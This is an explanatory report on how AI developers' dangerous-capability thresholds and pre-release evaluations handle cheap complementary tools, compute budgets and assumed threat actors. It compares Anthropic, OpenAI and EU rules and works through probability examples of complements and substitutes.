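# Accounting for cheap complementary tools when setting dangerous AI capability thresholds

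## What is a dangerous capability threshold, and what is it meant to predict?

A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which the developer, or a rule that binds the developer, calls for stronger safeguards. Most thresholds concern misuse, especially help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers test a new model before release and compare the results with the threshold to decide how closely to guard the model or whether to release it. Twelve companies published or updated plans for doing this in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

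The tests often cover one model by itself, with few outside tools and a fixed, fairly small allowance of computing. Someone who set out to misuse the model could exceed both limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a cyber range called The Last Ones, a mock computer network on which testers can stage an attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model tested could complete the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word, and the token budget caps how much a model may read and write during a task. A test with a smaller budget would have recorded a failure even for a model that could complete the range for someone willing to pay for more computing.

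More computing is fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), written with the security company Irregular, reports that attempts on a separate set of cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. An increase that large could push a model over a threshold without any change to the model itself.

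### From test score to safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, compares several kinds of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A developer could set a threshold on the computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. It could also limit risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they fix an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but those regulators have decades of accident data and AI has nothing comparable. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and have become the most common choice. The Forum calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk" and warns that thresholds of this kind may miss how people use a system after release.

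*Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how developers get from a score to a decision in stages. They first work out with specialists how a serious harm might come about. The quickest test then compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the inquiry can usually stop there. Otherwise, evaluators may check whether the model supplies the skills that specialists think a would-be attacker currently lacks and needs to succeed. In the most demanding test, people attempt a safe imitation of a large part of the scenario, some with the model and some without it.

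Under an if-then commitment, the developer applies measures it chose in advance if the model crosses the threshold. James Zhang (2026) gives two examples in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A company may restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and may withhold it from the public altogether if it crosses a high one, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns.

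In this procedure, a developer can use a low score to rule out danger. The reasoning is roughly that the model failed at a critical step, so people equipped with the model would also fail at that step, and lighter safeguards are therefore enough. The weak part is the claim about people, which holds only if they cannot get past the step by adding something else to the model. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning quoted by James Zhang, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The term does not specify whether the results are too low or too high.

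### The vocabulary of combination

A *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a recipe for bread. *Scaffolding* is extra software around the model that helps it with particular tasks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a calculator app, which would help a model avoid arithmetic mistakes when scaling a recipe from two loaves to fifty. A model with enough scaffolding to work through many steps by itself is an *agent*. It could compare flour prices, place the order and enter the delivery in a calendar.

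*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. A poor answer to one vague question reflects the question as much as the model. Elicitation also affects scores on harmless tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the token budget on a dozen very hard mathematics problems from 1 million to 10 million increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models.

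An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot see what users do with their copies or take the copies back. Omissions in testing are therefore more serious for open-weight models than for models that stay on a company's own servers, because users can keep attaching new tools to their copies for years.

Suppose a beginner who wants to bake a decent loaf has a cookbook, videos and a neighbour who bakes. Together, these are her *baseline*. *Uplift* is the change in what she can achieve when she also uses an AI model. If the videos already teach her what the model would, her uplift is close to zero, however good the model's answers are. *Marginal risk* applies the same comparison to harm. It is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*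 (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. James Zhang adds that a shared baseline is often hard to establish.

A *complement* is something that makes a capability more valuable when someone uses the two together. Kitchen scales are a complement to a recipe written in grams. A second cookbook with a recipe for the same bread is a *substitute*, because it serves the same purpose and makes the first recipe less valuable. *Composition* means combining several models or tools to do what none of them does alone. For example, one program reads a photograph of a handwritten recipe, another translates it, and a spreadsheet works out the quantities for a party.

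Better instructions cannot remove some obstacles. A *bottleneck* is a step that limits the whole undertaking however well the other steps go, such as baking when there is no oven. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly, such as recognizing by feel when dough has been kneaded enough.

### Ladders and gates

The same model can matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used the image of a ladder leading up to a gate to explain this in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026). The gate is the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how difficult that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be.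 The rungs are the things the actor needs to get there, including expertise, money, equipment, materials, staff, access and a means of distribution.

Actors rarely start from nothing. A criminal organisation already has some of the resources and skills it needs to cause harm, a professional laboratory has others, and a state may have most of them. AI can add to these by supplying information, writing code or working out why an attempt failed. In Musheno's account, whatever is still missing matters as much as what the AI has supplied. For example, a model can produce propaganda in any quantity without providing an audience that trusts the source, or help plan an experiment without providing a laboratory. Even an impressive skill therefore counts as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. It becomes significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause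 the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal.

Musheno wants evaluators to report more than a benchmark measures. They should first state the harmful outcome, the actor, what the actor already has, and the bottleneck that the model weakens. They should then report how much the model changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the need for expertise, which human tasks and physical constraints remain, and whether the same ability also helps defenders. James Zhang found that developers often leave the actor unspecified. He proposes defining the actor's existing abilities and resources before testing starts, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

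An assessment of what an actor has, what AI adds and what is still missing describes a single moment. Some gaps would take years and a great deal of money to fill, while others could be filled in an afternoon with a free program, a second model or another $50 of computing. An assessment that treats every gap as a lasting barrier will make the actor look further from the threshold than they are. The value of one resource can also depend on having another. A recipe in grams is of limited use to someone without scales, so a test of the recipe alone would give it a low score, which would no longer apply once that person bought a cheap set of scales.

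### Ability, uplift and harm

Discussions of dangerous AI tend to conflate three questions: how capable the model is, how much it adds for a given actor, and how much harm becomes feasible as a result. A benchmark addresses only the first. To measure how much the model adds, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends giving the same tasks to people with ordinary tools, to the model alone, and to people working with the model. The people with ordinary tools provide the baseline, and the model's results alone are needed to tell whether the people working with it contributed anything or merely passed on its answers.

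A model's ability can differ greatly from the uplift it gives users. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, but the models often did better on their own than the novices using them. The novices had left some of the available help unused, so the models' own scores would have overstated how much these novices gained. Training or better software might close the gap and increase the uplift.

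*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks in a real laboratory, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, though people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion, but it showed no sign of a gain like the one on the computer tasks.

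A person can gain real skill and still be unable to cause a disaster. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes public harm as the result of a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. The others may require physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Existing controls on physical materials may affect the actual risk more than anything about the model does, and a malicious actor may already have better tools for the purpose.

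### Two rival claims

The claim to be tested is that stand-alone evaluations systematically understate uplift, meaning that they err mostly on the low side. The argument is that evaluators give a model a small budget and few tools, while real actors can cheaply add computing, ordinary software, other models and a few helpers. If an addition is a complement, its value appears only in combination, so testing the model by itself will miss it. The developer then takes a low score as grounds for lighter safeguards. If it has published the weights, it cannot reverse that decision when somebody later finds a complement that the evaluation missed.

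AISI's results support part of this. The institute concludes that fixed-budget tests "can systematically underestimate frontier agentic capability". However, this finding concerns the first of the three questions. It applies to uplift only if the actor could use the extra performance and had no equally good way to do the same work already.

The rival claim is that stand-alone evaluations *overstate* uplift, because physical and organisational barriers remain even with the model's help. A model can answer laboratory questions better than an expert while the person reading its answers still cannot do the work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that cheap early benchmarks may suggest a danger that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm. Adding resources to a model can also improve its performance very little. On HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues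 raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million and gained about 0.3 points.

Both claims can be true of the same test. It may understate what the model does with tools and overstate what a novice does with the model. The dispute is then over which error is larger, and the answer probably differs by field. As CSIS points out, a cyber operation can take place entirely online, so more computing and better software can help with nearly every step. In biology, materials and laboratory work limit how much they help, and a cheap addition is evidence that a test understates the danger only if it eases that bottleneck. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best single piece of evidence here that tests overstate what novices can do, but its design could have skewed the result in either direction. Every participant had a fully equipped laboratory, which few novices could arrange for themselves,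 and none could ask another person for help, which a real group could add fairly cheaply.

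## What do the thresholds now in force assume about tools?

A developer that defines a threshold in terms of uplift has to decide whose uplift counts and what that person or group already has. Developers have answered these questions differently, and some have answered them only in part.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and a policy page updated on 2 December still listed it as the newest version (Anthropic, 2026). This version sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons.

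A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not specify what tools or money these people have, or what their results should be compared with. Two evaluators could therefore follow the same wording and get quite different results, if one gave test participants only a search engine and the other added specialised software and a few helpers.

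The novel-weapons threshold is much more specific. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. In the footnotes, Anthropic's example of the team it has in mind is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. It estimates that the world has perhaps hundreds of suitable specialists, and it sets the level of harm at COVID-19 or worse. The baseline for comparison is a world in which the best AI models date from 2023.

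The assumption of a funded team affects the measured uplift in two opposite ways. The team can buy equipment and software and hire staff, so the measured uplift excludes any help from the model that the team could have paid for instead. But the team can also act on advice that would be useless to someone without a laboratory, so good advice helps it more. The team therefore starts with many complements in place. It has most of the rungs on Musheno's ladder, and the test is whether the model supplies the missing one. The threshold is still high, because a model could help the team a great deal and remain below it if the team still needed the specialist.

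Anthropic has previously changed which threat actors its thresholds consider. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it revised the novel-weapons threshold, saying it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The current footnote refers to teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

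The policy's other two thresholds concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks, where cheap software and extra computing power can help with nearly every step.

### What a baseline fixed in the past does

In an invented example, a team would succeed in 2 of 100 attempts using models from 2023, 10 using models that anyone can download today, and 12 using a new model. The new model's uplift is 10 percentage points over the 2023 models and 2 points over the models available for download today.

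The fixed date helps developers catch gradual change. If they compared each model only with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a large change without any single model crossing the threshold. But with a fixed date, a new model can cross the threshold because of abilities that are already widespread, and restricting access to it would then remove little of the danger.

Tools released after the fixed date are harder to handle. Suppose a free design program came out in 2025. Anthropic's footnote keeps newer AI models out of the comparison world, but it is unclear whether it also excludes other new software. If evaluators give the program only to the team with the model, they credit the model with everything the program does by itself. If they give it to neither team, they miss whatever the model and the program can do together. To learn what the model adds for a team that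 already has the program, they have to give the program to both teams.

Anthropic does consider other companies' current models, but at a later stage. It allows itself to argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the existing risk.

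### How hard Anthropic has to try, and how often

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger level. In 2024 the company replaced both with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods kept going out of date. The current policy, version 3.4, mentions that requirement only in its list of past changes and contains no stated standard for elicitation.

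This matters because evaluators sometimes leave out additions that cost almost nothing. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. These included best-of-N, where evaluators keep the best of several attempts by the model, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

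Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A cheap new program that made an existing model more dangerous would not trigger a separate analysis, though Anthropic could account for it in the next regular report. The 2024 policy was closer to covering this case, since it treated six months of accumulated improvements made after training as grounds for reassessment.

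Without a fixed standard, outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to report. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still largely depend on self-reporting. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research-automation threshold, or if the Trust requests one. Crossing a weapons threshold does not by itself require a review.

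### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. The baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so nearly everything chatbots have contributed counts as uplift. "Unlimited access" makes the uplift smaller, because it gives the comparison group every tool of 2021, and few real novices had them all. No experiment can reproduce this baseline exactly. The comparison group in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used the internet as it was in 2025, so evaluators would have to estimate how people with only the tools of 2021 would have done.

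The Critical thresholds explicitly mention tools attached to the model. For cybersecurity, the threshold describes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. For biology, one way a model can reach Critical is by completing the whole process by itself once someone connects it to tools and equipment. The High thresholds do not mention attached tools, although a novice or a small group would probably gain more from a cheap program than an expert would.

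OpenAI makes up for some of this in its testing rules. It tries to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. Its evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If the company plans to release the weights, they should also retrain the model as an adversary might. This standard is much more demanding than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but it concerns what evaluators attach to the model, not the adversary's other resources.

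OpenAI has already applied the Critical threshold to a model combined with tools, rather than to the model alone. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

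### When a low score is only a lower bound

OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolding keeps improving and someone may later get more out of a model than the evaluators did.

Before release, OpenAI puts every covered model through automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. If a model stays below them, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the High or Critical threshold. But the test results are only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the committee can't support that conclusion without some idea of how much better the model could do with other tools.

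OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, partly addresses this. OpenAI adds safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. It does not put a number on the margins, so it is hard to tell whether they would cover a jump like the one in AISI's illustration, where a larger token budget raises the success rate from 5% to 30%.

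The two OpenAI documents also differ in whether they specify an actor. The *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold for cybersecurity names none, but the corresponding tier in the governance framework refers to "small organizations", which gives evaluators a better idea of what staff and software to assume.

OpenAI tests again when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that its existing safeguards don't cover. Examples include a much more capable agent, a release of weights and a significant new feature, all of which are changes OpenAI makes itself. For tools that other people build, the company commits to monitoring new elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed".

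### Public rules on tools and actors

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more explicit about tools. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluators to be at least as good at eliciting a model's capabilities as the misuse actors in the scenario they are testing. They must also match the scaffolding and tools expected in actual use, including any that the developer knows are already used with similar models. Developers have to update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains access to more tools or uses more computing. A new complementary tool could therefore prompt a reassessment if the developer notices it.

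The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance on misuse, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI 800-1, sets no capability thresholds. Developers choose the actors and the danger levels, and consider which steps towards harm the model helps with and what the actor could already do by other means. They can therefore account for complementary tools, but two developers could follow the guidance and still assume very different actors when testing the same model.

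### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on what a model can do from limits on how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

A risk threshold can account for cheap tools more easily. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year attempt some attack with a model's help, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. Then a free program comes out that raises each group's chance to 1 in 1,000. The expected number rises to 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. The risk is now ten times as high, but the model would get the same score in a stand-alone test because it has not changed.

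Nobody knows the real numbers, so Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A developer can then allow for complementary tools when it works out how capable a model would have to be to make the risk unacceptable. But if tools later improve or become cheaper, a less capable model may produce the same risk. The threshold should then come down, which will happen only if someone repeats the calculation.

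In practice, developers often blur the distinction between capability and risk. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a threshold for models that give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm measures risk, and it depends on everything else those actors have. Anthropic likewise defines its known-weapons threshold by capability, but recommends that developers whose models cross it make a strong argument that users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to meeting that standard itself.

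OpenAI's documents specify how severe a harm must be, but not how likely it may become before the company has to act, which a risk threshold would need to include. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risks covered by OpenAI's governance framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

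### The Mythos 5.1 decision

Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. Before releasing the model, the company also tested whether it crossed the novel-weapons threshold and concluded that it did not. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but found weaknesses in how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

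The decision rested mainly on the judgment of experts who worked with the model and found that its strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance fell short. The reviewers noted that there may have been fewer than ten such experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check its chemical and biological findings, although it had done so for some other risks.

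The reviewers doubted that Anthropic had elicited the model's full ability in an automated test of analysing and designing biological sequences. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. It gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at about $50 and a comparable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They thought the model might have done better with more resources, and asked Anthropic either to show how the score changed with extra computing or to justify the limit.

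The reviewers were right to ask, because the threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars, and such a team would not stop at $50 if another $500 might help. On AISI's cyber range, no model finished using fewer than 30 million tokens, thirty times the allowance in this test. But that is a different field, and McFadyen and colleagues found that much larger budgets barely improved scores on medical conversations. Since the decision depended mostly on the experts' judgements, a better score on this one test might not have changed it. Scores at several budgets would have shown whether the limit affected the result.

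| Document | Assumed actor | Assumed tools | Baseline | Rule for re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Not stated | Risk report every 3–6 months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable public release |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Not listed, but the team can buy them | World with only 2023 AI models | Same |
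| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant background | Best available scaffolds during testing | Unlimited access to 2021 tools | New or changed deployment that could plausibly cross a threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Anyone; the model needs little or no guidance | Tools attached to the model | Not stated in the threshold | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Misuse actors in the developer's scenario | Scaffolding and tools expected in use | Developer chooses | Material change in capabilities, including through new tools or more computing |

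## When does a cheap tool multiply a capability, and when does it replace it?

Testing a model on its own tends to understate its uplift when a cheap tool complements the model, and to overstate it when the tool can substitute for the model. Four probabilities are enough to distinguish the two cases.

### The tool belongs in both arms

Let P be the chance that a particular person completes a task. That person may have the model, the tool, both or neither. A stand-alone test measures the model's uplift as

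P(model) − P(neither)

If the person could easily get the tool, though, the model's uplift is

P(both) − P(tool)

The tool is on both sides of this subtraction. P(both) − P(neither) would instead measure the uplift from the model and the tool together.

The stand-alone figure and the figure with the tool differ by an amount called complementarity:

C = P(both) − P(model) − P(tool) + P(neither)

If C is positive, the model and the tool are complements, and the stand-alone test understates the difference the model makes by exactly C. If C is negative, they are substitutes, and the test overstates that difference. Medical researchers use the same formula in factorial trials, where each patient gets one treatment, the other, both or neither. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, call the result the interaction between the treatments on an additive scale.

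Some additions are useless without a model. For example, a larger token budget doesn't help people who have no model, so P(tool) equals P(neither). Everything the extra tokens add to the model's success rate therefore counts as extra uplift. A design program or a search engine is different, because people can also use it without the model.

### Two aids for two steps

Suppose someone wants to mend a washing machine. They have to find the faulty part and then replace it, and they have a 0.1 chance of managing each. An AI model raises the chance of finding the fault to 0.8. A $15 wrench made for this machine raises the chance of replacing the part to 0.9. If luck at one step has no bearing on the other, the chance of a working machine is the two chances multiplied together:

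- with neither aid, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- with the model only, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- with the wrench only, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- with both, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The model adds 0.07 when tested alone. It adds 0.63, nine times as much, for someone who owns the wrench, and C is the difference, 0.56. The model is equally good at finding faults in both cases, but a person without the wrench can't act on most of its correct diagnoses.

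Together, the model and the wrench raise the chance of success by 0.71. The model alone would raise it by 0.07 and the wrench alone by 0.08, so the remaining 0.56 appears only when someone has both. There is no obvious way to divide that 0.56 between them. Someone trying to prevent the repair could take away either one with nearly the same effect, since the chance falls to 0.09 without the model and to 0.08 without the wrench.

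### Difference or ratio?

The model's uplift, measured as a ratio, is the same with or without the wrench. It multiplies the chance of success by eight in both cases (0.08 ÷ 0.01 without the wrench and 0.72 ÷ 0.09 with it).

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio of this kind as the main measure of harmful uplift, and report that Anthropic has used it in its own studies. They suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The washing machine model exceeds that threshold even when tested alone, with an eightfold increase. If the threshold were instead ten extra successes per 100 attempts, the model would fall below it when tested alone, with seven, but far exceed it with the wrench, with 63.

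This problem has no purely mathematical solution. Walter and Belo point out that if two treatments do not interact on one scale, they must interact on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* similarly notes that if a cause and a second factor both influence an outcome, the cause's effect varies with the second factor on at least one scale. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give yet another answer for the washing machine. The model multiplies the odds by about 8.6 without the wrench and by 26 with it.

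The claim that stand-alone tests understate uplift is therefore incomplete without a stated measure of uplift. Anthropic's term "significantly help" and OpenAI's term "meaningfully" do not specify one.

The difference is a better measure of danger than the ratio because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes, the quantity a risk threshold should be based on. But the ratio can be easier to measure. Evaluators can't safely test every step of a serious attack, and the chances of success on the untested steps cancel out of the ratio if the model doesn't affect them. Evaluators could then learn that a model makes success eight times as likely without knowing how likely success is. They would still need at least a rough estimate for the untested steps to calculate the number of extra successes.

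Ratios are also hard to interpret when the baseline chance of success is near zero. Suppose nobody can replace the part without the wrench. Without it, the chance of success is zero with or without the model, so the stand-alone difference is zero and the ratio is undefined. For people with the wrench, the model still raises the chance of success by 0.63. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite when a model raises the chance of success from zero, and they want such cases to get the closest scrutiny. A stand-alone test would never flag this case, because nobody succeeds with the model alone.

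Even if the model raises the success rate by the same ratio with and without the tool, the effect is harder to detect without it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about 76 people in each group. In a trial of that size, using the chances from the washing machine example, about one person without the model and six with it would succeed on average if nobody had the wrench. Chance could easily hide that difference. If everyone had the wrench, the numbers would be about seven and 55. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, and the number required depends heavily on which tools people start with.

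### When the tool does the model's job

Suppose the person is handier and has a 0.5 chance of replacing the part. This time the cheap tool is a fault-code reader, which helps with diagnosis, as the model does. The chance of finding the fault is 0.1 unaided, 0.8 with the model, 0.7 with the reader and 0.85 with both. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives the chance of a working machine: 0.05 with neither, 0.40 with the model, 0.35 with the reader and 0.425 with both.

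The model raises the chance of success by 0.35 when tested alone, but by only 0.075 for someone who has the reader. C is −0.275, so the two are substitutes. The ratio also falls, from eight to about 1.2, so the stand-alone test overstates the model's uplift on either measure. Taking the model away from someone with a reader would achieve little, since their chance of success would fall only from 0.425 to 0.35.

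The model and the reader add so little to each other because they mostly miss the same faults. If their failures were unrelated, at least one of them would find the fault 94% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.3), and the chance of a working machine would be 0.47. The model would then add 0.12 for someone with the reader, which is more than before but still about a third of what it adds for someone without the reader. An older AI model that anyone can download may substitute for a new one in the same way that the reader substitutes for the model here.

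A helper can be a complement to the model or a substitute for it. If the model finds faults, an assistant who replaces parts is a complement, and one who also finds faults is a substitute. To tell whether the model's uplift is larger or smaller than in the stand-alone test, an evaluator therefore has to know which steps an actor's colleagues and software help with, not just that the actor has three colleagues and $1,000 of software.

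### One step that almost always fails

If the manufacturer in the wrench example had stopped making the part years ago, and the person had a 1 in 100 chance of finding one, neither the model nor the wrench would improve that chance. All four chances of success would be a hundredth of what they were, and so would every difference between them.

| Case | Neither | Model | Tool | Both | Added by model, no tool | Added by model, with tool | Ratio, no tool | Ratio, with tool |
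|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aids help different steps | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 8 | 8 |
| Aids help the same step | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.35 | 0.075 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Different steps, and a scarce part | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.0072 | 0.0007 | 0.0063 | 8 | 8 |

The scarce part is the bottleneck. The wrench still makes the model nine times as useful, but the model's uplift for someone with the wrench is only 0.0063. A model that always found the fault would raise the chance of success with both aids only from 0.0072 to 0.009. A second supplier who doubled the chance of finding the part would raise the chance of success to 0.0144. If some cheap service raised the chance of finding the part to 0.5, the model's uplift for someone with the wrench would rise fiftyfold, to 0.315, with no change to the model or the wrench.

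An uplift can be dangerous even when a bottleneck keeps the chance of success low. If 10,000 people with the wrench attempted the repair, about nine would succeed without the model and 72 with it. The 63 extra successes are harmless when the task is repairing a washing machine, but they would matter a great deal if each one were a disaster. A low chance of success is reassuring only if few people are likely to try, or if the harm from one success is limited.

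### The O-ring theory

Economists have studied this kind of multiplication for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, begins with the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In his model, a firm's expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is capital, α determines how much capital contributes, n is the number of tasks, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nothing went wrong. Each q is the average share of the product's value that one worker preserves when performing one task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might ruin one item in twenty, or might reduce the value of every item by 5%.

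Halving q in two of the tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts both output and the value of extra skill in all the other tasks by 75%, however many there are. The scarce washing machine part likewise reduces the value of a good diagnosis.

Multiplication can also turn small advantages into large ones. Kremer uses this to help explain why modest differences in workers' skill could lead to enormous differences in income between countries. If a job has ten steps and a model raises the chance of success at each from 0.5 to 0.6, each step improves by a factor of only 1.2, but the chance of completing the job rises from about 0.001 to 0.006, a factor of 6.2. The effect on the whole job would exceed the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but a study of any one step would find an effect well below it.

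Kremer assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. He notes an exception for backups, such as a second pilot who can take over if the first fails. A skilled backup helps most when the other pilot is poor, so the two pilots are substitutes, like the model and the fault-code reader.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, modelled the move from mass production to flexible manufacturing using mathematics that does not require choices to vary smoothly. This suits tools, which people usually either have or lack. The economists' later essay on Japanese business, *Complementarities and Systems* (1994), defines activities as complements if doing more of one increases the returns to doing more of another. For a model and a tool, their formal condition becomes

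P(model) − P(neither) ≤ P(both) − P(tool)

which is the same as saying that C is zero or more. The relationship is symmetric, so the wrench gains as much from the model as the model gains from the wrench.

The essay argues that companies elsewhere often failed when they copied single Japanese practices because the practices worked as a system. Changes that are useless or even harmful alone can help when made together. An evaluator who adds tools to a model one at a time could make the same mistake. If a job has three steps and each is impossible without its own tool, only a test with all three tools will show that the job is feasible.

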